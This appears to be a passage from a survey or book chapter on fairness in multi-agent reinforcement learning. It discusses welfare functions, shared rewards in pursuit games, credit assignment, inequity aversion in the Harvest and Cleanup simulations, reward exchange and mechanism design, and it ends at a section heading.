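The dispute is therefore about whether to compare gains as ratios. Suppose one person has 100 and another has 1. Under the last axiom, doubling the first person's return is as good as doubling the second's, so a gain of 100 for the richer person counts as much as a gain of 1 for the poorer. The advantage is that the ranking does not depend on arbitrary units. But anyone who thinks the worse off deserve more priority than this has a reason to reject the axiom, and without it the uniqueness result no longer applies. Mandal and Gan prove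 that under the policy with the highest Nash welfare, each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of what the best maximin policy would have given them. With ten people, this guarantee still allows a person to lose up to nine tenths of that amount.

The paper also studies the regret of learning a fair policy in an unknown environment, meaning the total shortfall in welfare over all training episodes compared with the best policy. For maximin and generalised Gini welfare, it gives an algorithm whose regret does not grow with the number of people. For Nash welfare, it proves that for every learning algorithm there is an environment in which regret is at least a constant times *n*(*H*/2)ⁿ√(*SAT*), where *n* is the number of people, *H* the number of steps per episode, *S* the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *T* the number of episodes. This lower bound grows exponentially with *n*.

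The regret bound for Nash welfare grows exponentially with the number of people mainly because the largest possible score does. If each of *n* people can earn up to *H*, Nash welfare can reach *H*ⁿ. With episodes of ten steps, the highest possible score is 100 for two people and 100,000 for five. Mandal and Gan's algorithm has regret of at most about *nH*ⁿ⁺¹*S*√(*AT*), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Divided by the largest possible score, that is *nHS*√(*AT*), which grows only in proportion to the number of people. The bound therefore does not show that a designer needs exponentially more data for each person added. Generalised Gini welfare has a smaller regret bound than Nash welfare but takes longer to compute. The algorithm's planning step is efficient for maximin and Nash welfare, but for generalised Gini welfare its running time grows faster than exponentially with the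 number of people, because the method has to allow for every order in which they might be ranked.

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in another paper called *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a harsher result about a different kind of fairness. They require that a learner never favour one action over another whose long-term reward is higher. If the actions are job candidates, a better candidate must never have a lower chance of being chosen than a worse one. Alamdari and colleagues compare this to the principle of treating like cases alike. This requirement needs no welfare function, and the policy with the highest ordinary return already satisfies it.

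The rule slows learning. Until the learner has good evidence that one of two actions is better, it has to choose both with equal probability. If the reward lies at the end of a long chain of correct choices, a learner that moves at random almost never reaches it. Jabbari and colleagues show that any learner that obeys the rule exactly can need time exponential in the number of states before it performs well. If the rule forbids only favouring a clearly worse action, the time becomes polynomial in the number of states.

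## Pursuit teams trained on a shared reward

In the doughnut shop and vaccine programme examples, a single system made every decision for the people it served. When several agents learn side by side, each has its own reward, and the designer has to decide whose payoffs to include in it. The simplest way to make the agents less selfish is to reward each one with the team's total payoff, which is almost as easy to write as a selfish reward.

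### Two herders and a capturer

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, tried this in a simulated chase. Three pursuers hunt one evader, and each pursuer chooses a heading at every step. The evader follows a fixed rule that steers it away from the pursuers and, where possible, through the widest gap between them. The reward is 50 for a capture and −0.1 for every step without one.

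Under individual reward, a pursuer earns the reward of 50 only if it captures the evader itself. Under mutual reward, every pursuer receives the sum of all three pursuers' rewards. Grupen and colleagues slowed the pursuers from 1.2 to 0.4 times the evader's speed over 125,000 training episodes. A faster pursuer can catch the evader alone, but at equal speed or below the pursuers have to work together.

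With individual reward, the capture rate fell quickly once the pursuers were no faster than the evader, and the team did no better than a hand-written rule of running straight at the evader. With mutual reward, the team kept up its capture rate until the pursuers were only half as fast as the evader. It did so by having two pursuers herd the evader towards the third, which captured it. In tests at equal speed, one pursuer made most of the captures that involved only a single pursuer. All three had the same abilities, and the design did not assign any of them the role of capturer.

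The mutual reward is the utilitarian total, so the team earns the same whether one pursuer makes ninety captures or three pursuers make thirty each, if both take the same time. Training favoured fixed roles because they produced more captures sooner.

Whether this outcome is unfair depends on what counts as a payoff. All three pursuers received the same reward during training, so by that measure the team was equal. Grupen and colleagues instead credit each capture only to the pursuer that made it. Their measure would suit salespeople who each keep their own commission better than footballers who split a prize.

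Individual reward did not guarantee an even split either. At speeds between 0.9 and 0.6, captures became more lopsided because only one pursuer still caught the evader. The others never earned the reward of 50, gradually stopped chasing and became unable to capture the evader.

*Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) shows the same weakness in a much smaller game. Two agents get 10 each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect, but one of them can also "sacrifice", which leaves it with nothing and gives the other 21. An agent that counts only the sum of the two rewards prefers the sacrifice, because 21 is more than 20. Ivanov and colleagues trained each agent on a weighted mixture of its own reward and the sum. Both agents defected when the sum had a weight of 0.3 or less, and both cooperated at weights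 from 0.4 to 0.8. At weights of 0.9 or more, one agent sacrificed itself.

In a larger survival game, two agents trained on the sum of their payoffs lived longer on average than selfish ones, but one of them collected all the food and water. Giving each agent's own payoff half the weight removed this inequality and gave the best survival. With a different learning algorithm, agents trained on the same sum did not exploit each other.

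### What an even split of captures cost

Grupen and colleagues define team fairness to measure the problem in the chase. They divide each agent's attributes into those that affect its performance, such as top speed, and "sensitive" ones that should not, such as identity. A team is exactly fair if *I*(*R*; *Z*) = 0, where *R* is the distribution of rewards within the team, *Z* is the sensitive attributes and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one quantity by knowing the other.

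In the chase, this score is the gap between the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of the actual captures and that of an even split. If each of three pursuers makes a third of the captures, the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If one makes 80% and the others 10% each, it is 0.92 bits, which leaves a gap of 0.66. If one pursuer makes them all, the gap is the full 1.58.

The score also improves when the team stops catching anything, because the outcome then no longer identifies individual pursuers. Grupen and colleagues acknowledge that such a team only shares failure equally, so they also report the capture rate.

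The Fair-E method enforces team fairness by giving every pursuer's network the same parameters. This makes the team's behaviour equivariant, which means that if two pursuers swap places, their actions swap too. The fairness proof also assumes that the pursuers have equal abilities and are equally likely to start in each other's positions. Under these conditions, every possible chase is exactly as likely as the same chase with the pursuers relabelled. Each division of the rewards is therefore as likely as its relabelled version, so a pursuer's reward is statistically independent of its identity.

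This guarantee covers the average over many chases. In a single chase, one pursuer may make the only capture, just as the winner of the coin toss gets all ten doughnuts.

A second method, Fair-ER, replaces the strict rule with a penalty. Each pursuer keeps its own network but loses reward in proportion to 1 − cos(*d*), where *d* is the angle between the headings that two pursuers' networks would choose in the same state. This term is 0 for identical headings and 2 for opposite ones, and a weight, λ, scales it. A squared difference would wrongly treat headings of 359° and 1° as far apart. The table shows how slow the pursuers could become before each method lost many captures, with the evader's speed set at 1.0.

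| Training | Captures held up until pursuer speed fell to about |
|---|---|
| Individual reward | 1.0 |
| Mutual reward | 0.5 |
| Mutual reward, Fair-E | 0.9 |
| Mutual reward, Fair-ER with λ from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.7 |

Fairness therefore barely reduced the team's performance when the chase was easy but reduced it substantially when the chase was hard. With too large a penalty (λ = 1), the team learned less well than under the strict rule, Fair-E.

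Identical policies rule out permanent roles but still allow temporary ones. For example, the rule "the nearest pursuer attacks and the other two block the target's escape" treats all three pursuers alike and satisfies the definition of equivariance. Grupen and colleagues attribute the lost captures to identical policies ruling out roles, but the losses show the limits of this training method, and a better one might find fair teamwork that loses fewer captures.

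### Credit and laziness

A shared reward can also hold down the total it is meant to raise. One reason is the credit assignment problem, which the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as working out how much each part of a system contributed to its overall success. According to the survey, a single outcome, such as a win or a loss, probably does not carry enough information to do this. If a pursuer happens to turn left just as a teammate makes a capture, the pursuer receives 50, and training makes it more likely to turn left next time.

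*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "spurious rewards" for rewards an agent receives because of what its teammates did. The problem gets worse as the team grows, because more of each agent's reward comes from other agents' actions.

They also describe the lazy agent problem. In their example, a two-player football team learns from the number of goals it scores. One player becomes the better shot. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) tests for laziness in pairs of agents playing a cooking game by replacing an agent's estimates of its own state, such as its position and orientation, with false ones. If the agent is doing useful work, the team's score collapses. In an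 extreme case, one of the two cooks never moved, and giving it false estimates did not change the score.

A reward based only on the team's total allows a lazy cook to share in it without contributing. It also allows the pursuers' division of labour, in which two contributed by herding but did not make the captures.

One remedy is to give each agent a difference reward, which measures how its own action affects the team's result. But calculating that effect can require knowing the whole system's state. Sunehag and colleagues instead train a network to express the team's expected return as a sum of terms, one for each agent, using only the team reward and each agent's own observations. In two-player maze tasks, this value decomposition did much better than independent learners or a single central controller.

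But a sum of separate terms cannot represent every task. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) examines a game in which two agents each decide whether to repair a broken component, and the system works if at least one component does. Suppose a repair costs 1 and a system failure costs 10. The best outcome is a single repair, for a total cost of 1. An agent's repair saves the team 9 if the other agent does nothing and wastes 1 if the other also repairs. The best-fitting sum averages these to a gain of 4, so both agents repair and the team pays 2.

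Sunehag and colleagues also recommend sharing network weights between agents to avoid laziness. This produces the same symmetry that Grupen later used for fairness. Sunehag and colleagues note that the symmetry is undesirable when a task needs specialised roles, in which case they give each agent a label for its role. All these remedies divide up credit to raise the team's total reward, and a team that assigns credit perfectly could still give every capture to one pursuer.

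### Rewarding a low coefficient of variation

*Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) makes the reward depend on how evenly utility is distributed among the agents. It defines an agent's utility as its average reward per step so far, and measures unfairness by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the agents' utilities divided by their mean. If four agents share a machine and one uses it 70% of the time while the others use it 10% each, the coefficient is 1.2. If each uses it a quarter of the time, it is 0.

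Simply giving every agent this coefficient as a penalty would bring back the credit problem, because the figure depends on what all of them do. While one agent occupies the machine, the other three can do nothing to lower it. Jiang and Lu therefore split the measure into one part for each agent. They assume that resources are scarce and that self-interested agents would use them fully anyway, so a single agent hardly affects the mean. What it can affect is its own distance from the mean. Its "fair-efficient" reward is

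(*ū*/*c*) / (*ε* + |*u*/*ū* − 1|),

where *u* is the agent's utility, *ū* is the mean utility, *c* is the largest reward available in one step and *ε* is a small number, 0.1 in the experiments, that prevents division by zero. The top of the fraction rewards full use of the resource, and the bottom penalises any distance from the mean, above or below. In the example with the machine, if *c* is 1, the agent with 70% earns 0.13 and those with 10% earn 0.36 each. With equal shares, all four would earn 2.5.

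Jiang and Lu prove that if every agent learns the best policy for this reward over an unlimited period, the agents use the resource fully and divide it equally. In practice, a single policy had trouble learning when to take and when to hold back, so they gave each agent a controller that chooses one of four sub-policies every 25 or 50 steps. The first sub-policy is trained only on the agent's own ordinary reward. The other three are trained to behave in varied ways that the controller can tell apart, and in one of the games they learned to keep away from the resource. The controller, which is trained on the fair-efficient reward, mostly chose the selfish sub-policy when the agent was below the mean and the others when it was above.

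Three simulations tested the method. In the first, four agents shared one machine. In the second, ten agents ate ghosts, and each ghost made the eater bigger and faster. In the third, five agents collected gems to make parts, and a finished product needed one part from each agent.

| Agents' reward | Machine in use | CV | Ghosts eaten | CV | Products made | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 96% | 1.57 | 791 | 0.86 | 19 | 0.38 |
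| Team average | 84% | 0.75 | 527 | 0.86 | 9 | 0.63 |
| Fair-efficient, single policy | 57% | 0.22 | 251 | 0.06 | 15 | 0.18 |
| Fair-efficient, two levels | 90% | 0.17 | 830 | 0.06 | 48 | 0.10 |

Equality reduced efficiency somewhat in the first simulation but not in the other two. Among the selfish ghost-eaters, one agent ate about 200 ghosts and another ate only one, yet the group ate fewer in total than ten agents that were similar in size to each other. The factory simulation favours equality by design, because surplus parts are worthless.

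Training agents on the team average produced lower totals than training them selfishly in all three simulations, the opposite of what happened in the chase. Jiang and Lu attribute this to the difficulty of improving an average that depends on every agent. The tasks probably matter too, since an agent can use a machine or eat a ghost without help, while a slow pursuer can't catch the evader alone. As on the simulated farm, a fair reward alone was not enough. The single policy learned poorly from it, and the two-level structure that did better included a selfish policy.

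Whether equal shares are the right aim is debatable. In *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018) want stronger agents to leave something for weaker ones but still earn more than them. They reduce an agent's reward according to how much it has recently received. In one version, further rewards count for nothing once the recent total passes a threshold. An agent needs to know only its own reward history, whereas a summed reward requires seeing everyone's payoffs and the fair-efficient reward requires an estimate of the mean. In their two-player games, weaker agents obtained more, though the effect largely disappeared when resources were scarce.

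### Leaving the agents selfish

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, take fairness out of the agents' rewards. They argue that agents with competing aims can't be expected to give up their own payoff for the group. Each agent learns only its Q-values, which estimate its own long-term return from each action. A central arbitrator collects the Q-values and decides who gets what. An ordinary arbitrator would choose the allocation with the highest total, but theirs, called GIFF, first adjusts each Q-value according to how much the action would improve a chosen measure of fairness, given what every agent has received so far.

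Evaluating each agent separately misses how its actions affect what other agents can take. Suppose that two agents have received 20 and 4 units, that one more unit is available, and that the measure is the sum of the logarithms of their totals. If the richer agent takes the unit, the measure rises by 0.05. If it passes, the poorer agent can take the unit and raise the measure by 0.22, but an evaluation of the richer agent alone would show no gain from passing. Kumar and Yeoh therefore add a correction that discourages well-off agents from taking what others could use.

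GIFF beat strong existing methods in simulations of ridesharing, homelessness prevention and job allocation. The designer can also change the fairness measure, or its weight against the total, without retraining the agents. But the scheme depends on agents reporting their Q-values honestly, because an agent that exaggerated them could win resources that would do more good elsewhere.

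## Shared orchards and polluted rivers: penalising inequality between agents

Agents can remain selfish under an arbitrator like GIFF because the arbitrator decides who gets what. Fishing fleets that share a stock usually have no such arbitrator, and each fleet can take more than its share. This is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. Researchers have tried to resolve such dilemmas among learning agents by changing the agents' own rewards, and one of the best-known changes is a penalty for inequality.

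### The orchard and the river

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses two simulations in which five agents move around a grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing an apple if at least three apples are close by, 2% if there are two, and 0.5% if there is one. An agent that picks the last apples in an area gets the reward immediately, but all the agents lose the future crop.

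In Cleanup, the apples depend on a distant river. Waste builds up in the river, and above a certain level no apples grow. Agents have to leave the orchard to remove the waste, and they earn no reward for doing so. An agent does best by staying with the apples while others clean, but if every agent stays, the apples stop growing. In both games, an agent can also fine another with a beam, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

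Agents rewarded only for their own apples do badly in both games. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a version of Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the orchard going, but groups of five to seven stripped it. An agent that picks an apple gets the whole benefit but bears only a share of the lost regrowth, and that share shrinks as the group grows.

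Selfish agents don't always ruin the resource. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, most selfish pairs kept apples growing, according to *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), but one agent did the cleaning while the other ate almost all the apples. Similarly, *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a version of Harvest in which the beam removes its target from play for a while. The orchard survives there because some agents learn to shut others out, which leaves fewer to feed. (Current language models don't fully resolve either kind of dilemma, as *OpenSocialJax* (2026) found.)

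### A penalty for having less and a penalty for having more

Hughes and colleagues borrowed their penalty from a model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a game with *N* players, player *i* has the utility

*Uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − α/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*, 0),

where both sums run over all the other players *j*. The first term is the player's own payoff. The second adds up how far the player is behind each player who has more, and the third adds up how far it is ahead of each player who has less. The weights α and β set the strength of the two penalties. Hughes and colleagues nickname the dislike of having less "envy" and the dislike of having more "guilt".

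Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose that one of five agents has 10 apples and the others have 4 each. The leader is ahead of the others by 6 on average, so it loses 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 and ends up with a reward of 9.7. Each of the others is 6 behind the leader and level with the other three, so its average shortfall is 1.5. It loses 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 and ends up with a reward of −3.5.

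The original formula compares final payoffs, but in Harvest and Cleanup the rewards arrive at different times. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one three steps later, comparing rewards at each step would register inequality twice. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, which are running totals that decay over time, like those of Kumar and Yeoh. The decay factor is γλ, where γ is the ordinary discount factor and λ is an extra parameter. The agents can see everyone's totals.

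### Guilt cleans the river, envy guards the orchard

The two penalties worked in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents collected far more apples than selfish groups, and two of the five cleaned a lot. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. Envy did not help. An envious agent can fine the agents ahead of it, but a fine does not directly make cleaning more attractive.

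In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly. Agents must hold back, but which apples they should leave depends on a layout that keeps changing, so guilt gives a noisy signal. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent among five was enough. That agent fined others as they took too much.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that the penalty works partly as an early warning, because without it an agent has to learn by trial and error that picking apples now means fewer apples hundreds of steps later.

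Both solutions had drawbacks. The envious agents preserved the orchard but lost a lot of reward to fines. The guilty agents were easy to exploit, so cooperation in Cleanup required most of the group to be guilty. Envy also made agents destructive in a simpler game, where two players sat in separate rooms and one began with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player could press a button that removed the richer player's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples.

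### Four extra things to specify

A selfish agent in these games needs only its own reward. An agent with the inequality penalty also needs every other agent's reward at every step, the two weights, a rate at which old rewards fade, and a common unit for comparing rewards.

The designer has to choose the weights and the rate of fading together. Suppose one agent steadily collects one more apple than another every ten steps. The gap between their smoothed rewards grows to 1 if γλ is 0.9 and to 5 if γλ is 0.98, so the same α or β gives a penalty five times as large in the second case.

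The other agents' rewards are easy to read in a simulation but usually unavailable elsewhere. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. They propose instead that each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then apply this model to what it observes of the others to estimate the reward it would have received in their place.

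In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that used these estimates collected more in total than agents that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off agent received more than twice as much as the worst-off agent in the other group. In Harvest, true rewards gave the highest total, but almost all of the extra went to a single agent. The method is most direct when all agents value things alike. When they differ, the estimate reflects the observer's tastes, so an agent that loves apples would overestimate how much they are worth to an agent that doesn't. Mohamed and colleagues thus replace the missing data with an assumption about how to compare agents, a question on which Arrow and Harsanyi disagreed.

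### Equal shares of very little

Like the pursuers' fairness score, a penalty on inequality can reach its best value when everybody gets nothing. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) shows this in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. The players got an extra reward whenever their payoffs were equal. When this reward was nearly all that mattered, proposers always offered half, while responders demanded 30%, 50% or 80% about equally often. Demanding 80% meant rejecting the fair offer, but responders had little reason to avoid it because two payoffs of zero also earned the reward for equality.

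Social value orientation, an idea from psychology, has a similar problem. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) adapted it for learning agents. It describes the division of rewards between an agent and the others as an angle, θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward). The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if rewards are equal, and 90° if the agent gets nothing while others are rewarded. Each agent has a target angle and loses *w* × |target − θ|, where *w* is a weight. One apple each and a hundred apples each both give 45°, so this term does not favour the larger harvest.

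McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. The table shows the average collective return.

| Target angles in the population | Harvest variant | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° (equality) | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 564 |
| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Populations that aimed at equality did little better than selfish ones. The comparison is a little unfair to them because McKee and colleagues chose *w* by testing altruistic agents. The altruistic populations collected much more, but their rewards were concentrated on a few agents and shared less equally than in most other populations. Pursuit teams trained on a shared reward divided their captures similarly.

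Measuring only inequality can make a poor method look good. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) compared seven training methods in a version of Harvest where two of four agents always started near the apples. It measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything. Inequity aversion had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.087, but its agents collected few apples.

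### A prisoner with five extra years

In Harvest and Cleanup, all agents can usually do the same things and earn the same rewards. An agent that is ahead has therefore probably taken too much or cleaned too little, so inequality is a reasonable proxy for selfish behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents have unequal opportunities.

The paper illustrates the problem with a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners can stay silent, which counts as cooperating, or confess. Prisoner B has an earlier conviction, which adds five years to B's sentence whatever happens. The last two columns rescale each prisoner's results so that 0 is that prisoner's worst possible sentence and 1 is the best.

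| Outcome | Years for A and B | Gap in years | Normalised results | Gap after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 1 and 6 | 5 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0 |
| Only B confesses | 3 and 5 | 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Only A confesses | 0 and 8 | 8 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Both confess | 2 and 7 | 5 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0 |

Without a fairness term, B saves one year by confessing, whatever A does. With the inequality penalty applied to the years, B's utility is −6 − 5α if both stay silent, because B serves six years, five more than A. If B alone confesses, B serves five years and A's sentence rises from one year to three, so B's utility is −5 − 2α. The penalty therefore rewards B for harming A, raising the gain from confessing from 1 to 1 + 3α, which is 16 if α is 5.

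Guilt has the opposite effect on A. If β is above 1/3, A does best to stay silent whatever B does, so A stays silent and B confesses. Together they serve eight years, one more than if both had stayed silent. In the ordinary dilemma, without the five extra years, both staying silent would have been stable with the same β.

After normalisation, the gap is zero when both prisoners stay silent and appears when only one confesses. The penalty then falls on the prisoner who exploits the other. But the designer has to adjust the weights, because Demir and colleagues normalise only the quantities that the agents compare, and a prisoner's own sentence still counts in years. Confessing saves one year and opens a gap of 1, so β must now be above 1 to deter it.

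### Three corrections

Normalisation is the first of three corrections Demir and colleagues propose. In a longer game, it rescales each agent's smoothed reward relative to the lowest and highest values the agent has had so far. The second correction multiplies α and β by a separate factor for each type of agent, so that agents with more influence over the others have a stronger social motive. The third removes the need to see everyone's rewards all the time. Agents that can see each other exchange their current values, along with their most recent information about agents out of sight.

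One test used a version of Harvest with ten agents, five of which earned 1.5 per apple and five 0.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With a target angle of 45°, the low earners learned to narrow the gap by using their beams to remove the high earners from play. With the corrections, both types of agent cooperated and returns were higher.

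In the Coins game, a red agent and a blue agent earn rewards for picking up coins of either colour, but taking the other agent's coin reduces that agent's reward by more than the taker gains. Selfish agents took everything and averaged a return of zero. When one agent earned more per coin than the other, ordinary inequity aversion produced only partial cooperation, while with the corrected version both agents learned to collect only their own coins. The corrections also helped when the agents had different abilities, such as beams of different widths.

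The experiments applied all three corrections together, so they do not show how much each one contributed. The second correction also gave the designers more to specify, because they set its factors by hand. These factors ranged from 4 to 13.5 in the inequity-averse agents. Demir and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn the factors.

### Which advantages to leave alone

Normalisation treats the difference between two agents' ranges as acceptable. This may be right for the prisoners if B's earlier conviction justifies five more years. But if B's sentence were longer because the court discriminated against people like B, the calculation would be the same, and normalisation would hide the injustice.

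Normalisation can reverse which agent counts as worse off. Suppose one agent's smoothed reward has ranged from 0 to 10 and is now 5, while another's has ranged from 0 to 1 and is now 0.9. Their normalised values are 0.5 and 0.9, so the agent with the higher reward counts as worse off. Measuring well-being by satisfied desires has the same flaw.

Demir and colleagues compare their approach to progressive taxation, where people who earn more contribute more. The comparison suits their second correction, which expects more from agents with more influence. It suits their first correction, normalisation, less well, because a progressive tax narrows income gaps while normalisation ignores them.

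Kim and Sycara make the opposite assumption in another version of Coins. Here 15 of every 16 coins are green, and when an agent takes a coin of the other agent's colour, it gains 1 and the other agent loses 2. If each agent collects only its own colour, 32 coins give the green agent a reward of 30 and the red agent a reward of 2. Demir and colleagues would call this full cooperation. Kim and Sycara call it unfair and want the green agent to give up some of its coins. If the red agent takes seven green coins, it ends up with 9. The green agent loses those seven coins and another 14 in penalties, so it also ends up with 9. Equalising the rewards in this way reduces the total from 32 to 18.

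Their training method calculates two changes to an agent's policy, one that would raise its own return and one that would raise the group's average. If the two conflict, the method uses the change that raises whichever return is lower, without the part that would reduce the other return. In the game with unequal coins, the two agents ended up with nearly identical returns. The two research groups disagree about whether the green agent is entitled to what it gains by luck, which no experiment can settle.

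### Adding up logarithms

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, avoid comparing agents' payoffs directly. They give agent *i* the utility

log *Rᵢ* + α Σ log *Rⱼ*,

where *R* is an agent's payoff, the sum covers all the other agents, and α now measures altruism. With α = 1, every agent maximises the sum of everyone's logarithms, which ranks outcomes in the same way as Nash welfare.

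In a dilemma where both players get 3 if they cooperate, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 1. Defecting raises the player's own term by log(5/3) and lowers the other's by log 3, so cooperation is stable if α is at least log(5/3)/log 3, or about 0.46. If the players added up plain payoffs instead, α would have to be at least 1, because the defector gains 2 and the other player loses 2.

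Like Nash welfare, this utility needs no common unit, but it needs a baseline because only positive numbers have logarithms. The prisoners' payoffs are negative, so a designer could instead count the years of freedom each has left out of ten. Mutual silence is then stable if α is at least 0.89. If the designer counts out of twenty years, 0.62 is enough. B, who has less freedom to begin with, needs the higher level of altruism in both cases.

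Xu and colleagues tested their objective on seven agents in Cleanup. With α = 1, the group collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and all seven agents ate similar amounts. A group trained on the plain total collected about 40. Only two of its agents learned to harvest, and its Gini coefficient was close to 0.8.

A perfectly trained group that maximised the plain total would collect at least as many apples as any other, so this shortfall comes from training and does not show that the total is a worse objective. Xu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the credit assignment problem, which trapped the agents in fixed roles. Their own objective has a milder form of the same problem. Of the levels of altruism they tried, 0.7 gave the most apples and 1 the fewest.

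The test was also easy. Episodes lasted only 100 steps, and Xu and colleagues say that apples grew back too fast to be really scarce. They have no proof that their algorithms converge. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) has since tested algorithms for the wider α-fairness family on the same two games.

### How much reward agents must exchange

Willis and colleagues ask how much agents need to care about each other before a dilemma disappears. Each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that its new reward is

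*R′ᵢ* = *sRᵢ* + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) · Σ *Rⱼ*.

With *s* = 1 the agents are selfish, and with *s* = 1/*n* each receives the team average. The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. For the two prisoners it is 2/3. If A stays silent, confessing takes one year off B's sentence and adds two years to A's. With the exchange, B gains *s* by confessing and loses 2(1 − *s*), so B prefers silence when *s* is below 2/3. The calculation is the same for A. The five extra years cancel out because B's choice doesn't change them.

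To find the level in a complex game, Willis and colleagues first trained agents to be selfish, then lowered *s* in stages until the group reached its best performance. With seven agents, the level was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup, so the agents had to give away about 70% or more of their rewards. At the lower ends of these ranges, an agent still valued its own apple 2.5 times as much as another agent's in Harvest, and twice as much in Cleanup.

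In a third game, agents could eat red mushrooms, which rewarded only the eater, or green ones, which rewarded everybody. Eating a mushroom made more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent did best in the long run by eating green, and the game turned out not to be a dilemma. Selfish learners usually ate red anyway. They learned to eat green only when Willis and colleagues started with one agent and added the others gradually.

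The methods in this section depend on different facts about payoffs. The table applies each method to a single choice and shows whether two changes to one agent's payoffs can alter what the agents have reason to do.

| Objective | Add the same amount to all of one agent's payoffs | Multiply all of one agent's payoffs by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | No | No |
| Inequity aversion | Yes | Yes |
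| Inequity aversion, normalised | No | Yes |
| Logarithms of payoffs | Yes | No |
| Reward exchange | No | Yes |

Only the selfish objective passes both tests. Normalised inequity aversion fails the second because an agent's own reward becomes ten times as large while the penalty stays the same.

Reward exchange is designed to maximise the total reward and places no condition on how agents share it. After training in Cleanup, one agent had become a full-time cleaner that harvested nothing. Suppose that *s*, the share of its own reward that each agent keeps, is 0.25, and that the other six agents collect 700 apples each. After the exchange, the cleaner has a reward of 525 and each harvester has 612.5, which is fairly equal. But the cleaner has still eaten no apples, while each harvester has eaten 700. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits in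 this way, in which case a nation in the cleaner's position would receive money. In a simulation, the exchange may be only a number used in training, and Kim and Sycara exclude such transfers when they measure fairness.

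## Simulated taxes and voted redistribution: fair rules for self-interested players

Inequity aversion and reward exchange both change an agent's objective. A government can't change its taxpayers' objectives, but it can change which choices best serve their self-interest. If its rules were good enough, every player could keep a selfish objective, which is easy to specify, and the outcome could still be fair.

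Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (*Deep mechanism design*, 2025) explain that the planner who sets the rules doesn't know what people want, and that people may lie about it if lying helps them. Some rules remove the reason to lie. Suppose a buyer values a painting at £100 and everyone submits one sealed bid. If the winner pays their own bid, the buyer has to bid below £100 to gain anything. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, the buyer can do no better than bid exactly £100. When the highest rival bid is £80, any higher bid wins the painting for £80, and when it is £120, winning would cost the buyer £20 more than the painting is worth to them.

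Under the second rule, selfish buyers bid honestly and the painting goes to whoever is willing to pay the most for it. This is efficient, but it doesn't account for who could afford to bid. A planner who also wants a fair distribution still needs an objective that describes one. Two research groups trained neural networks as planners for selfish players. One group wrote a formula for the planner to maximise, and the other used people's votes instead.

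### Gatherers, builders and a tax planner

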